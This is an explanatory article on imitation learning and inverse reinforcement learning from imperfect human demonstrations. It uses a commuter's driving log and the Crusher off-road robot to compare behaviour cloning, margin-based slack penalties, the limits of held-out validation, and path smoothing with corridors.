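# Learning from imperfect human demonstrations: when to ignore inconsistencies and when to fit them

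## What does a learner take from a demonstration, and how do demonstrations go wrong?

Imitation learning, or learning from demonstration, is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recorded demonstrations, usually by people. These demonstrations are imperfect because people press the wrong button, take unnecessarily long routes, act on habits they regret and disagree about how to do the task. A program that copies every detail also copies these errors, while one that ignores too much detail can miss the purpose of the task. Methods for deciding how much detail to copy differ mainly in what they assume about the errors.

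Imperfect demonstrations have become a bigger problem as demand for robot training data has grown. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score, works poorly on tasks that random attempts almost never complete. *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get more data* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI, describes a 2017 experiment on hammering a nail in simulation. Training took 50 hours even with hand-designed hints in the score, but about six with 25 human demonstrations. Companies now pay people to steer robots through chores, or to wear cameras while they clean flats. Potter's understanding, in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), is that only a fraction of the data from remotely steered robots is useful for training.

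### A drive to work

Suppose a commuter's car logs every trip. A state describes the situation at one moment, here the stretch of road the car is on. An action is a choice open to the driver in that state, such as turning left at the next junction. A demonstration, or trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions from home to office. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including stretches of road this commuter has never driven.

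A reward function is a numerical score that stands for what the driver wants, and a cost is a negative reward. Researchers commonly build the score from features, which are measured properties of the behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their map had more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between segments as actions. They described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. The reward of a trip is then a weighted sum,

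reward = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θₖfₖ,

where each f is a count and each θ is the weight that the driver places on it.

Suppose the commuter's motorway route has 10 miles of motorway, 2 miles of local street and 4 turns, and the local route has no motorway, 8 miles of local street and 10 turns. With weights of −1 per motorway mile, −3 per local mile and −0.5 per turn, the motorway route scores −18 and the local route −29. A driver who dislikes motorways enough to weight those miles at −3 too would score the routes at −38 and −29, and would take the local route.

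### From the record to a policy

Behaviour cloning is the direct method. It treats each recorded state as a question and the person's action as the correct answer, and trains a policy by supervised learning to give that answer. For a robot, the question is what the cameras and joint sensors register at one moment, and the answer is the operator's next movement. The usual training loss is

loss = −Σ log π(a | s),

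summed over all recorded pairs of state s and action a, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to whatever the person did. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, derive this formula and point to its weakness. The derivation calls for the action the person meant, a*. The dataset holds a = a* + ε, where ε is the person's error, and a developer who puts a in place of a* trains the policy to reproduce the errors.

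Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a longer way round. It infers a reward function from the demonstrations and hands that function to a planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm, which computes a policy. In their survey Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, put the contrast as "how" the expert acts against "why". The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, set the inference out in Bayesian terms:

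P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

P(R) is how plausible a reward function R is before the learner sees any data. Each later factor is the probability that a person with that reward would have acted as this person did.

A practical advantage of IRL is that if the motorway closes, a planner with the commuter's weights can work out a new route, whereas a cloned policy may have no relevant examples to draw on. But IRL needs an explicit assumption about how wants lead to actions, and that assumption can be wrong. The data also don't determine a unique reward. Ziebart and colleagues note that many sets of weights make the same behaviour optimal, including the set in which every weight is zero.

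### Five kinds of imperfection

Random slips are errors that would differ on another attempt. In Sagheb and Losey's example, someone teaching a robot arm to play air hockey misses the puck or presses the wrong joystick button. If slips fall evenly around the intended action, they will average out over more demonstrations.

Collecting more data does not correct for a consistent bias. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats departures from the person's wishes as random noise will infer that the person wants to smoke, and each further cigarette will strengthen that inference.

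People also disagree with one another. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Imitating the Imperfect* that data from electric cars mix drivers of widely varying and unknown skill, yet most methods assume that all demonstrators are equally good or close to expert. They instead estimate an expertise level for each demonstrator from the data, defined as the probability that any one of that person's recorded actions came from the best policy. Their model still assumes a single best policy for everyone, so it does not fit two drivers who want different things, such as a fast trip and a quiet one. Ranking those drivers by skill would not settle which of them to copy.

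Some apparent errors are sensible decisions whose reasons are missing from the record. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tracked drivers in Minneapolis–St Paul by GPS for up to 13 weeks. Only 13.5% of commute trips matched the fastest route exactly, or 21.7% if a 10% difference is allowed. But over all trips, about half of the chosen routes took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest, and almost 90% took less than five minutes longer. Zhu and Levinson suggest that drivers may have been dropping off a child, stopping briefly for coffee or enjoying some other quality of the road. A GPS trace does not show whether a driver had such a reason or judged badly. A choice can also look mistaken because the person lacked information. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes the person knew it was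 closed will wrongly infer that they like going for walks.

The last kind of problem comes from the machine. Sensors lose detail. Ziebart and colleagues had to fit sparse GPS points to the road map, and they discarded roughly 30% of trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. With video, a program has to guess what the actions were before it can learn from them. In Steinhardt and Evans's example of two pilots in a cockpit, an action may be a nudge of the controls or a nod. Ziebart and colleagues also observe that a planner cannot perfectly describe what people do if it represents only part of the relevant situation. For example, if the map omits a ban on left turns, a detour made to obey the ban looks wasteful. These problems overlap with missing reasons, since a sensor in the back seat would have revealed the child on the way to school.

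### Suboptimal and inconsistent demonstrations

A demonstration is suboptimal when it scores lower than the best available behaviour under the demonstrator's own reward function. If the commuter prefers the motorway but misses the slip road one morning and crawls through town, that trip is suboptimal. A learner that saw only this trip could not tell that it was suboptimal, because many reward functions make the route through town the best choice.

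Inconsistency is a property of several demonstrations together. Take one trip by each route, under the same conditions. The motorway route has 10 more motorway miles, 6 fewer local miles and 6 fewer turns than the local one. For the motorway trip to be the better choice, the weights must satisfy

10θ₁ − 6θ₂ − 6θ₃ > 0,

and for the local trip to be the better choice the same expression must be less than zero. No weights do both. At exactly zero the routes tie, and each is as good as the other. That solution is always available, and the all-zero reward is the extreme case of it, so the idea of inconsistency has force only once the class of reward functions leaves out such indifference. A method that looks for a reward under which every demonstration beats its rivals then has no solution. It must either permit violations at a price, which is the job of slack variables, or use a model in which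 better routes are merely more probable, as the maximum entropy principle provides.

Suboptimality and inconsistency can occur separately. Someone who takes the same pointless detour every morning is suboptimal but consistent. A driver who is indifferent between two routes and alternates between them makes no error, but a learner that assumes a strict preference will classify the trips as inconsistent. The classification also depends on which features the learner uses. If a feature records whether a child is in the car, two trips that seemed contradictory without it may each be the best choice.

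### Fitting noise and smoothing away intent

That last repair can be repeated until every calendar date has its own weight. The reward function can then make any set of trips optimal, but it can't predict tomorrow's. This is overfitting, which *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) defines in the standard way: the model fits its training data well but fails on new cases. Underfitting is the opposite fault, in which the model is too simple to capture a real pattern. For example, a learner that treats every trip through town as a lapse will miss the pattern of the school run.

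Sagheb and Losey show both faults by varying one parameter. A simulated teacher demonstrates a V-shaped rule, a = |s| − 0.5, with a random error of up to 0.5 in either direction. Their method lets the policy replace each demonstrated action with any other action within a radius Δ. With Δ = 0, this is ordinary behaviour cloning, and the learned curve follows the errors. A larger radius gives a simpler curve. With no limit on the radius, any deterministic policy satisfies the loss, so a straight line is enough and the V shape is lost.

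### Why held-out demonstrations are a weak test

In ordinary supervised learning, developers routinely guard against overfitting by setting some labelled examples aside, training on the rest, and keeping the model that does best on the held-out examples. This works because most of the labels are correct. In imitation learning, the labels are what people did, and the held-out demonstrations contain the same kinds of error as the training demonstrations.

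Suppose developers score a policy by its squared distance from the demonstrated action, a* + ε, where a* is the intended action and ε is the demonstrator's error. The policy with the lowest expected error on new demonstrations gives the average demonstrated action in each state, which is a* plus the average of ε. If the errors average to zero, that is the intended action. If the commuter always brakes half a second late, a policy that brakes half a second late gets the best possible score, and one that brakes on time scores worse.

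Testing a policy on held-out demonstrations can reveal that it has memorised one-off slips. *Train Offline, Test Online* (2023), a benchmark for real robots, includes such a check on 100 trajectories. A cloned policy trained for 2,000 passes through the data had higher held-out error and earned markedly less reward on the physical robot. The check cannot detect errors that recur in the held-out demonstrations.

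In IRL, the gap between predicting a person's actions and identifying their purpose can be even wider. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the real goal could reach 100%, but small mistakes in its account of the plan can push it below 99%, so that the wrong model scores higher. Finer data might expose the difference, since people who study for an exam go about it differently from people who like reading. Steinhardt and Evans consider this objection reasonable, but answer that simple models have beaten better-justified ones before. For years, language models that ignored grammatical structure predicted text better than models built on it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano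 considers the extreme case, in which a perfectly accurate model of a person yields a perfect mimic, but its accuracy gives no guidance on which of the person's decisions were mistakes.

Held-out tests can also be misleading for policies that act in the world, because they score the next action in situations that a person reached, while a working robot reaches situations through its own earlier actions. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), cloned policies reached their lowest held-out loss after 100 to 300 passes through the data, but their success rate kept rising long afterwards while the loss got worse.

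*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) provides the most direct measurement on a physical robot. Cowling trained four types of policy to pick up a ball with a cheap robot arm, then compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 real attempts. Within each type, lower error correlated with more success, but no more strongly than the number of training demonstrations did. Across types, the ranking was reversed. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of its attempts the arm never left its rest position.

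The training recordings for that policy began with a pause before the operator moved. When Cowling cut the pause out, success in matched runs rose from 2 of 40 to 34 of 70. The held-out scores had not predicted this improvement because the held-out recordings began with the same pause, so copying it did not worsen a policy's score. The study covers one task on one arm, and part of the inverted ranking arises because Cowling scored different policies over different lengths of time. However, two policies scored over the same length of time had almost equal errors and succeeded in 38% and 73% of attempts.

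### Ten trips to work

If the commuter's log covers ten trips from the same house to the same office, eight by motorway and two by local streets, then with the distances given earlier, the average trip has 8 miles of motorway, 3.2 miles of local street and 5.2 turns. These averages are the log's feature expectation, and some IRL methods use nothing else from the log.

Suppose a commuter takes the motorway on eight mornings and local streets on two, and a robot driver must choose a route on the eleventh. The count does not settle which route the commuter prefers. The commuter may want the motorway every time and have missed the slip road twice, or may like it only slightly better and choose inconsistently. The commuter may have had a child to drop off on two of the days, or someone else in the household may have been driving. The commuter may even prefer the local streets and join the motorway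 out of habit. Evans and colleagues constructed a case in which a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, and the café is still the likelier favourite.

The second question is separate from the first. If the two trips on local streets were slips, the robot should take the motorway every day. If they were school runs, it should take local streets when there is a child to deliver, which it can do only if it has that information. A robot that chose local streets at random on two mornings in ten would match the record, and would suit a commuter who likes to vary the route occasionally.

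## What if no reward makes every demonstration the best choice?

A natural starting point for inferring a reward function is to require that every demonstrated path score at least as well as every other path between the same two places. Write f(y) for the feature counts of a path y, yᵢ for the i-th demonstration and w for the weights, which appeared as θ above. The requirement is then

w·f(yᵢ) ≥ w·f(y) for every demonstration i and every alternative path y,

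where w·f(y) is the path's reward. This is a hard constraint, because a single violation, however small, rules the weights out. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell (2000), began from the equivalent requirement for a whole policy and characterised every reward function that meets it.

### Two failures of the hard requirement

The all-zero reward always meets the requirement. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) first considers excluding it by fixing the length of the weight vector at 1, but this still permits ties. In the commuter's case, weights proportional to −1.2 per motorway mile, −1 per local mile and −1 per turn give both routes the same score, so a planner with those weights has no basis for choosing between them.

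A margin removes the ties as well. In the simplest version, from McGill University lecture slides (2024), the demonstration must beat every alternative by at least 1. A margin also helps when the data are consistent. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that the weights furthest from violating any constraint are the most robust to small errors in the recorded data.

However, the commuter's ten trips now leave the learner with no solution. Suppose the only feature is whether a trip uses the motorway, and its weight is w, so the motorway route scores w and the local route scores 0. Each of the eight motorway trips requires w ≥ 1. Each of the two local trips requires 0 ≥ w + 1, or w ≤ −1. No value of w satisfies both constraints, and a single local trip among a thousand would cause the same failure.

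Ng and Russell's method for continuous states already used a soft penalty in case no reward could make the policy optimal, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024).

### Maximum Margin Planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, combined a margin with a price for violations. They were working on outdoor mobile robots, which plan their paths over a map that assigns a cost to every cell. A designer can usually say which path the robot should take, but finds it much harder to set the costs that would produce it. Their method finds the weights by solving a quadratic program:

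minimise ½‖w‖² + (γ/n) Σ βᵢζᵢ^q over w and all the ζᵢ,

subject to w·f(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ max over y of [w·f(y) + Lᵢ(y)] for each demonstration i.

The loss Lᵢ(y) measures how much path y differs from the demonstration, for example by counting the cells on y that the teacher did not visit. It replaces the fixed margin of 1, so a path that strays by one cell has to score only slightly worse than the demonstration, while a path through the wrong part of the map has to score much worse. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results when the loss rose gradually with distance from the demonstrated path. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell explain in *Learning to Search* that this gives the learner a notion of "almost correct", which is useful when the demonstrations are noisy.

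Each demonstration i has a slack variable ζᵢ, the amount by which it may fall short of its margin, and γ sets the size of the penalty for slack. The number of demonstrations is n, the factors βᵢ can correct for demonstrations of different lengths, and q is 1 for a linear penalty or 2 for a squared one. The term ½‖w‖² keeps the weights small. Without it, multiplying all the weights by a large enough number would make any lead, however small, meet the margin.

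The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the size of the map, but the program does not need to check them all. It only needs to compare the demonstration with the path that scores highest once the loss is included, which an ordinary planner can find. If the demonstration scores better than that path, it also scores better than the rest.

At the solution, each slack variable equals the shortfall of its demonstration exactly, because any more would cost something for no benefit. Ratliff and colleagues therefore substitute the shortfall into the objective. With λ = 1/γ, this gives the hinge-loss form:

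c(w) = (1/n) Σ βᵢ (max over y of [w·f(y) + Lᵢ(y)] − w·f(yᵢ))^q + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The name comes from the shape of the penalty, which is flat at zero while a demonstration wins by its full margin and rises once it does not. The shortfall cannot be negative if the demonstration is among the paths the planner considers. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues point out that a demonstration may not be among them, as when a delivery driver returns to a customer but the model allows only one visit to each. They suggest counting negative shortfalls as zero, which in effect ignores the demonstrations that produce them.

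To minimise c(w), the algorithm starts with every weight at zero and repeats a loop. For each demonstration, it adds the loss to the reward of every cell and plans the best path. The added loss makes wrong cells more attractive during training, so the demonstration has to win with a handicap. The algorithm then compares the feature counts of the planned path yᵢ* with those of the demonstration and updates the weights:

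w ← w − α[(1/n) Σ qβᵢζᵢ^(q−1)(f(yᵢ*) − f(yᵢ)) + λw],

where α is the step size and ζᵢ is the current shortfall. If the planned path has more left turns than the demonstration, the update lowers the weight on left turns. With a small constant step size the weights quickly get close to the best values, and with a suitably shrinking one they converge on them more slowly.

Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on overhead images. It learned to follow roads in a different region after training on one example path that kept to a road, and it learned to hide among trees after training on one that stayed under cover. For comparison, they trained a classifier on laser data to predict the next step directly. The classifier was right 70 to 85% of the time, but its paths matched the demonstrations poorly. These results support learning costs for a planner to use. The experiment on overhead images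 did not test how slack resolves contradictions, because the method learned each behavior from a single path.

### Linear and squared penalties

The ten trips do contain a contradiction, and they are simple enough to solve by hand. Let the loss be 1 for taking the other route, and let every βᵢ be 1. The shortfall is 1 − w on a motorway morning and 1 + w on a local one, or zero if that number is negative. With a linear penalty and w between −1 and 1, the objective is

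½w² + γ[0.8(1 − w) + 0.2(1 + w)] = ½w² + γ(1 − 0.6w).

Its slope is w − 0.6γ, so the minimum is at w = 0.6γ as long as that is no more than 1. Above 1, the eight motorway trips have no shortfall left to remove, while the shortfall of the two local trips continues to grow. The solution is therefore

w = min(0.6γ, 1).

Once γ reaches 5/3, the weight stays at 1. The eight motorway trips then have their full margin, and the two exceptions each have a slack of 2.

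With a squared penalty the objective is ½w² + γ[0.8(1 − w)² + 0.2(1 + w)²], and setting its slope to zero gives

w = 1.2γ/(1 + 2γ).

This tends to 0.6 as the price rises and never reaches 1.

| Price γ | w with linear slack | w with squared slack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The difference comes from the factor ζᵢ^(q−1) in the update. With q = 1 this factor disappears, so an exception affects the weight equally however far it misses its margin. With q = 2 an exception's effect grows in proportion to its shortfall. At w = 0.6, the eight motorway trips fall short by 0.4 each and the two local trips by 1.6 each. Both groups total 3.2, so their opposing effects on the weight cancel.

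A linear penalty therefore fits the majority and ignores the exceptions, while a squared penalty averages them in. Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2020) describe the same contrast for classifiers with two possible answers in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks*. Minimising the linear hinge loss shows only which answer has the majority, while minimising the squared version also gives information about that answer's probability. Here, a limit of 0.6 corresponds to a motorway share of (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80%.

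If w is the only consideration, the robot takes the motorway every day under either penalty, because both weights are positive. The choice of penalty matters once the robot has to weigh w against something else. Suppose the motorway introduces a toll, and the developers set its cost at 0.8 on the same scale. A robot with w = 1 pays the toll, and one with w = 0.6 switches to local streets. Neither weight is an absolute measure of how much the commuter likes the motorway, since doubling the loss would double both limits.

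Which penalty is better depends on why the commuter took the local route. If the commuter missed the slip road twice, those trips should be overridden, as they are with the linear penalty. If the commuter only slightly prefers the motorway, the squared penalty is better because it keeps some evidence that the preference is slight. Neither penalty makes up for a missing feature, such as one for school runs. Ratliff and colleagues used the squared penalty in their 2006 experiments, while *Learning to Search* describes the linear one.

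Linear slack does not protect against every outlier, because its update still includes the difference in feature counts, which can be very large for an unusual trip. Suppose the feature is motorway distance in units of ten miles. The motorway route is normally one unit long, but on the two local mornings a diversion would have made it five. The shortfall on those mornings is 1 + 5w, and near w = 0 the penalty has a slope of γ(−0.8 + 0.2 × 5) = 0.2γ. The best weight is then negative, so the robot learns to avoid the motorway even on ordinary days from two sensible decisions to avoid a long diversion.

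Developers also have to choose γ. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the regularisation strength based on performance on new data, for instance by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. This would not help in the original ten-trip example, because every positive γ gives a positive weight and the same prediction. All positive values would therefore score 80% on a held-out set with the same mix of trips.

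### How far slack solves the problem

Ziebart and colleagues objected that margin planning has significant drawbacks when no single reward function makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and much better than the alternatives. They expected such cases to be common.

Slack guarantees that a solution exists, because a large enough ζᵢ satisfies any constraint. Even all-zero weights are allowed if the slack covers the largest loss. *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach, 2021) explains that linear slack also gives a sensible answer when there are only two options and the model is flexible enough. With unlimited data, it then favours the option people choose more often.

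With more than two options, this can fail. If all mistakes count equally, the standard linear loss reliably identifies the most common option only when that option has a majority. Nowak-Vila and colleagues credit this result to Liu's *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (2007).

Suppose the commuter takes the motorway on four mornings, local streets on three and a riverside road on three. Give each route its own score, starting at zero, with a loss of 1 for any mismatch. The average shortfall is 1. Raising the motorway's score by a small amount t reduces the shortfall on four mornings and increases it on six, so the average becomes

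0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1 + t) = 1 + 0.2t.

Any other change to the differences between the scores also raises the average, so the best solution leaves all three routes tied, even though the motorway is the most common choice. More data in the same proportions would not break the tie. A city offers many routes between two points, so there may well be no route that drivers choose more than half the time.

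Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that the standard method works without a majority when the options lie along a line and the loss is the distance between them. They also discuss a modified "max-min" loss that removes the majority condition in general. Their 2020 experiments tested this loss on classification, ranking and sequence prediction, so the results do not show how well it would work on a person's driving.

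Maximum Margin Planning also returns a single best path, so it cannot represent a commuter who likes to vary the route or give the probability of a particular trip. On the Pittsburgh taxi data, it predicted routes somewhat less accurately than the maximum entropy model. Ratliff and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism that they aim to imitate behaviour directly, whether or not a real reward function lies behind it. That defence is reasonable for a robot that needs one good path across a field, but weaker if the aim is to find out what the commuter wants, because slack shows only that a trip did not fit. A large value can flag a possible outlier, but it does not distinguish a mistake, such as a missed slip road, from a deliberate detour, such as a school run.

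A method can also avoid some contradictions by not requiring every demonstrator to be an expert. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, ranked taxi drivers in Hangzhou by how much of the day they spent without a passenger. Their method looks for a reward under which the better-ranked drivers score higher, with slack for drivers who do not fit the ranking. It avoids treating a poor driver's route as the best available, but its results depend on the quality of the ranking.

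### Safety limits that people mostly respect

Some work on safety uses "soft constraint" in a different sense. In Maximum Margin Planning, a violation means that the learned reward does not fully explain a demonstration. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) studies limits that the demonstrator respects on average but may sometimes exceed. With a limit of 3 units of energy, trips that use 2, 2 and 5 units violate a hard constraint but satisfy a soft one. The developers supply the reward function, and the program infers the limit. It alternates between finding the most rewarding policy that the current constraint allows and revising the constraint so that the policies found so far violate it more, while the demonstrations still satisfy it on average. Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version recovers the demonstrator's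 behaviour under a uniqueness assumption, but their practical algorithm loses that guarantee. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) learns soft constraints as penalties in a maximum entropy model, so that a violation makes a path less probable. Gaurav and colleagues assume that the demonstrations are optimal or nearly so, given the reward and the limit. If a commuter avoids a safe road out of habit, their method may therefore infer a safety rule against using it.

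## How much of a demonstrated path should be smoothed or discarded?

Slack lets a learner accept a demonstration that does not fit, but that demonstration still affects the learned weights. Developers can also alter the demonstration by smoothing out small deviations or discarding parts. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) describes an early case, in which Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle, learned the costs of different kinds of terrain from human driving and hand-drawn routes. The researchers found that these demonstrations were often slightly too long, too close to obstacles or inconsistent from one moment to the next, and they changed the learning algorithm to deal with each fault.

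### Learning what terrain costs

The Crusher vehicle plans its route over a grid in which every cell has a cost. Engineers first hand-coded the function that turns sensor readings into costs. For the onboard sensors this took more than three years, and they changed the function's structure 145 times and its parameters more than 300 times, according to the project's logs. Silver and colleagues replaced it with a function learned from about 3 km of driving by three people using remote control. For planning from satellite and aerial data, experts demonstrated routes by drawing them on the image.

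The learning algorithm, LEARCH (short for "learning to search"), extends Maximum Margin Planning to cost functions that are not weighted sums. It also repeatedly plans a route and compares it with the demonstration, but it does so by counting how many cells of each kind of terrain the two routes cross. The cost of a kind of terrain should rise if the planned route crosses more of it than the demonstration does, and fall if it crosses less. LEARCH fits a simple function to these corrections so that they carry over to similar terrain, then multiplies the current costs by the exponential of a small multiple of that function. This keeps the costs above zero, as most planners require.

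Researchers still use closely related methods for off-road navigation. *Trailblazer* (Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) learns overhead cost maps by training a network through the planner. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) follows a "LEARCH-like procedure" with neural networks and a maximum entropy model, and assumes that the expert drives are locally optimal.

### Routes that are too long under any cost function

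Ratliff and colleagues observe that people often take routes a few percent longer than necessary. For example, someone may steer unusually far around an obstacle, or pass it on the left when the right was slightly shorter. If the ground is the same throughout, no cost function can assign the longer route a lower cost. Silver and colleagues call such a demonstration unachievable.

Suppose a person crosses 110 cells of uniform grass where the planner needs only 100, and let c be the cost of a cell of grass. Leaving the margin aside, the slack is

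110c − 100c = 10c.

Its slope is 10 whatever the value of c, so every pass through the loop lowers the cost of grass. The process could stop only at c = 0, where all routes tie, but the planner does not allow a cost of zero, so the cost keeps falling even though the demonstration contains no evidence about how grass compares with other terrain. This can spoil what the algorithm learns from better demonstrations. In one test with three training routes, a needlessly long path over grass lowered the cost of grass so far that the planner no longer reproduced one of the other routes.

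The remedy is to give the two routes equal total weight. Let U be the number of cells of a given terrain on a route and N the total number of cells on it. The original correction to the cost of that terrain is proportional to

U(planned) − U(demonstrated),

and the balanced correction is proportional to

U(planned)/N(planned) − U(demonstrated)/N(demonstrated).

If the planned route crosses 100 cells of uniform grass and the person drove across 110, the original correction is 100 − 110 = −10, while the balanced one is 100/100 − 110/110 = 0. If the planned route instead crosses 80 cells of grass and 20 of bushes, and the person drove around the bushes on 110 cells of grass, the balanced correction is −0.2 for grass and +0.2 for bushes, so the algorithm still learns a higher cost for bushes than for grass.

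Ratliff and colleagues prove that a closely related version, which divides the counts by their Euclidean length instead of their total, never points against the original correction. Dividing by the length or the total gave similar results in practice. The original and balanced corrections nearly agree when the routes cross very different terrain, and differ more as the terrain becomes more similar.

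In the test with three routes, balancing raised the cost of grass by about 12%, and the planner then reproduced the route it had missed. Silver and colleagues also compared the two kinds of weighting on larger sets of overhead routes. When a planner had generated the routes from a known cost function, the weighting made little difference, as expected, because those routes were already optimal. When experts had drawn them, balanced weighting did significantly better on held-out routes. It also did better on the recorded drives from Crusher's onboard sensors. This difference is good evidence that balancing corrects for a human imperfection, since a general improvement to the algorithm should have helped with both planner-generated and human routes.

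Balancing assumes that extra distance over similar ground is not evidence of what the driver wants. That is reasonable for terrain, but a wide turn may reflect a preference for gentle steering. Crusher's cost function covered only where the vehicle went, so the method treated a deliberate wide turn the same as a careless one. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that good driving also depends on which movements a driver prefers, and planned to learn costs for those too.

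### A corridor around the demonstrated path

Balancing does not help when a person drives slightly too close to a tree. Planners commonly enlarge obstacles to allow for the vehicle's size, so a path that passes too close appears to run partly through the tree. LEARCH then lowers the cost of trees to fit the path.

Silver and colleagues dealt with this by changing what a demonstration means. Instead of treating the recorded path as the best one, they assumed that the best path lies somewhere in a corridor around it. Let C(P) be the total cost of a path P, L(P) the margin for straying from the demonstration, and N the set of paths whose every cell is within a distance β of the recorded path. The objective becomes

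minimise λ·Reg(C) + min over P in N of C(P) − min over all P of [C(P) − L(P)],

where Reg(C) is a penalty on complex cost functions and λ sets its strength. The original objective had the cost of the recorded path in place of the first minimum. In each pass, the algorithm now finds the cheapest path inside the corridor and uses it as the demonstration. In a test with two paths that ran slightly too close to trees, this tripled the average cost of trees, and the planner then kept to the routes that people had intended.

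With a weighted sum of features and a suitable penalty, the original objective is convex, so it has no local minima other than the best solution. The cost of a fixed path is linear in the weights, and subtracting a minimum of linear functions preserves convexity. The change adds such a minimum, which can make the objective non-convex, so the algorithm can settle on a poor solution.

For example, suppose the person drove on grass, and the corridor also contains a strip of mud beside it. If the early costs are slightly lower for mud than for grass, the replanned demonstration runs through the mud, and the algorithm may then lower the cost of mud further. Silver and colleagues accept that this can happen with a single demonstration, but report that the problem disappeared in practice when they used several. That is plausible if the other demonstrations show people avoiding mud, but it may not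 hold for other data.

Replanning also helps with terrain that the robot has not yet sensed. Crusher's onboard cost function covered only the area within about 20 m, and the rest of the route depended on other estimates. A driver who can see a clearing ahead may take a route that makes no sense under those estimates. The corridor applies only to the part of the path that the robot has sensed, so the algorithm can replan the rest to fit those estimates, even if the corridor has zero width.

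### How wide should the corridor be?

If the corridor covers the whole map, both minima in the objective range over the same paths. Apart from the margin, every cost function fits perfectly, so we learn nothing from the demonstration. Sagheb and Losey's method for policies has the same problem when there is no limit on how far it can change the demonstrated actions.

Silver and colleagues measured what happens between the extremes by training with corridors of different widths and testing on held-out human routes. They scored each planned route by the average over its cells of

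1 − exp(−d²/σ²),

where d is the distance to the nearest point on the person's route and σ sets how quickly the penalty grows. A score of 0 means that the routes coincide, and scores near 1 mean that they are far apart. They did not smooth the held-out routes.

With overhead data, narrow corridors gave a lower loss than no corridor, but the benefit disappeared as the corridor widened. Silver and colleagues concluded that wide corridors smoothed away critical information. The recorded drives showed the same pattern for corridors up to 180 cm wide. However, all the losses for the onboard system lay between 0.588 and 0.604, so even the best width reduced the loss by less than 3%.

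They also varied the flexibility of the cost function, starting with a weighted sum and adding up to nine new features, each a simple decision tree learned from the drives. Held-out loss fell at first, then rose as the function began to overfit. A developer can therefore limit the fitting of noise by smoothing the path or by simplifying the cost function.

Silver and colleagues suggest automatically choosing the corridor width with the lowest held-out loss. This works for random wobbles because if drivers stray equally to either side of a good line, that line best predicts a new drive, and a corridor that recovers it should score well. But held-out drives share any consistent fault, such as passing too close to trees, so a corridor wide enough to correct the fault can score worse than one that preserves it. The width with the lowest loss is the one that best predicts human routes, and it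 may smooth them less than the best driving requires.

The right amount of smoothing or discarding can also vary along a single route. Ratliff and colleagues propose corridors that narrow at pinch points, where the exact path matters, and widen elsewhere. They also suggest separate corridors when an expert considers two routes equally good. To set the widths, a developer would need to know where precision matters, which a recorded path does not show.

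### Paths that the vehicle can plan

A demonstration can also be noisy because the robot's planner chooses paths differently from the driver. Crusher had a long-range planner that ignored the vehicle's turning limits and a short-range planner that chose repeatedly among a small set of feasible manoeuvres. A person's swerve around a rock could match a sequence of those manoeuvres but no single one, and this mismatch introduced errors into the learned costs.

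Silver and colleagues reduced this noise by replacing the demonstrated movement at each moment with a manoeuvre that the short-range planner could choose. They first learned a rough cost function with the long-range planner. They then picked the manoeuvre with the lowest average terrain cost, after adding a penalty that favoured progress towards the goal. This went further than using a corridor, because it changed the demonstration to suit the machine even where the person had driven well.

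They compared four onboard cost functions over more than 150 km of autonomous driving, with 295 legs between waypoints for each:

| Cost function | Average commanded speed (m/s) | Safety stops per 100 legs |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 3.24 | 2.7 |
| Learned with the long-range planner | 3.34 | 5.4 |
| Learned with the short-range planner | 3.28 | 3.4 |
| Learned with the short-range planner after replacing movements | 3.39 | 3.0 |

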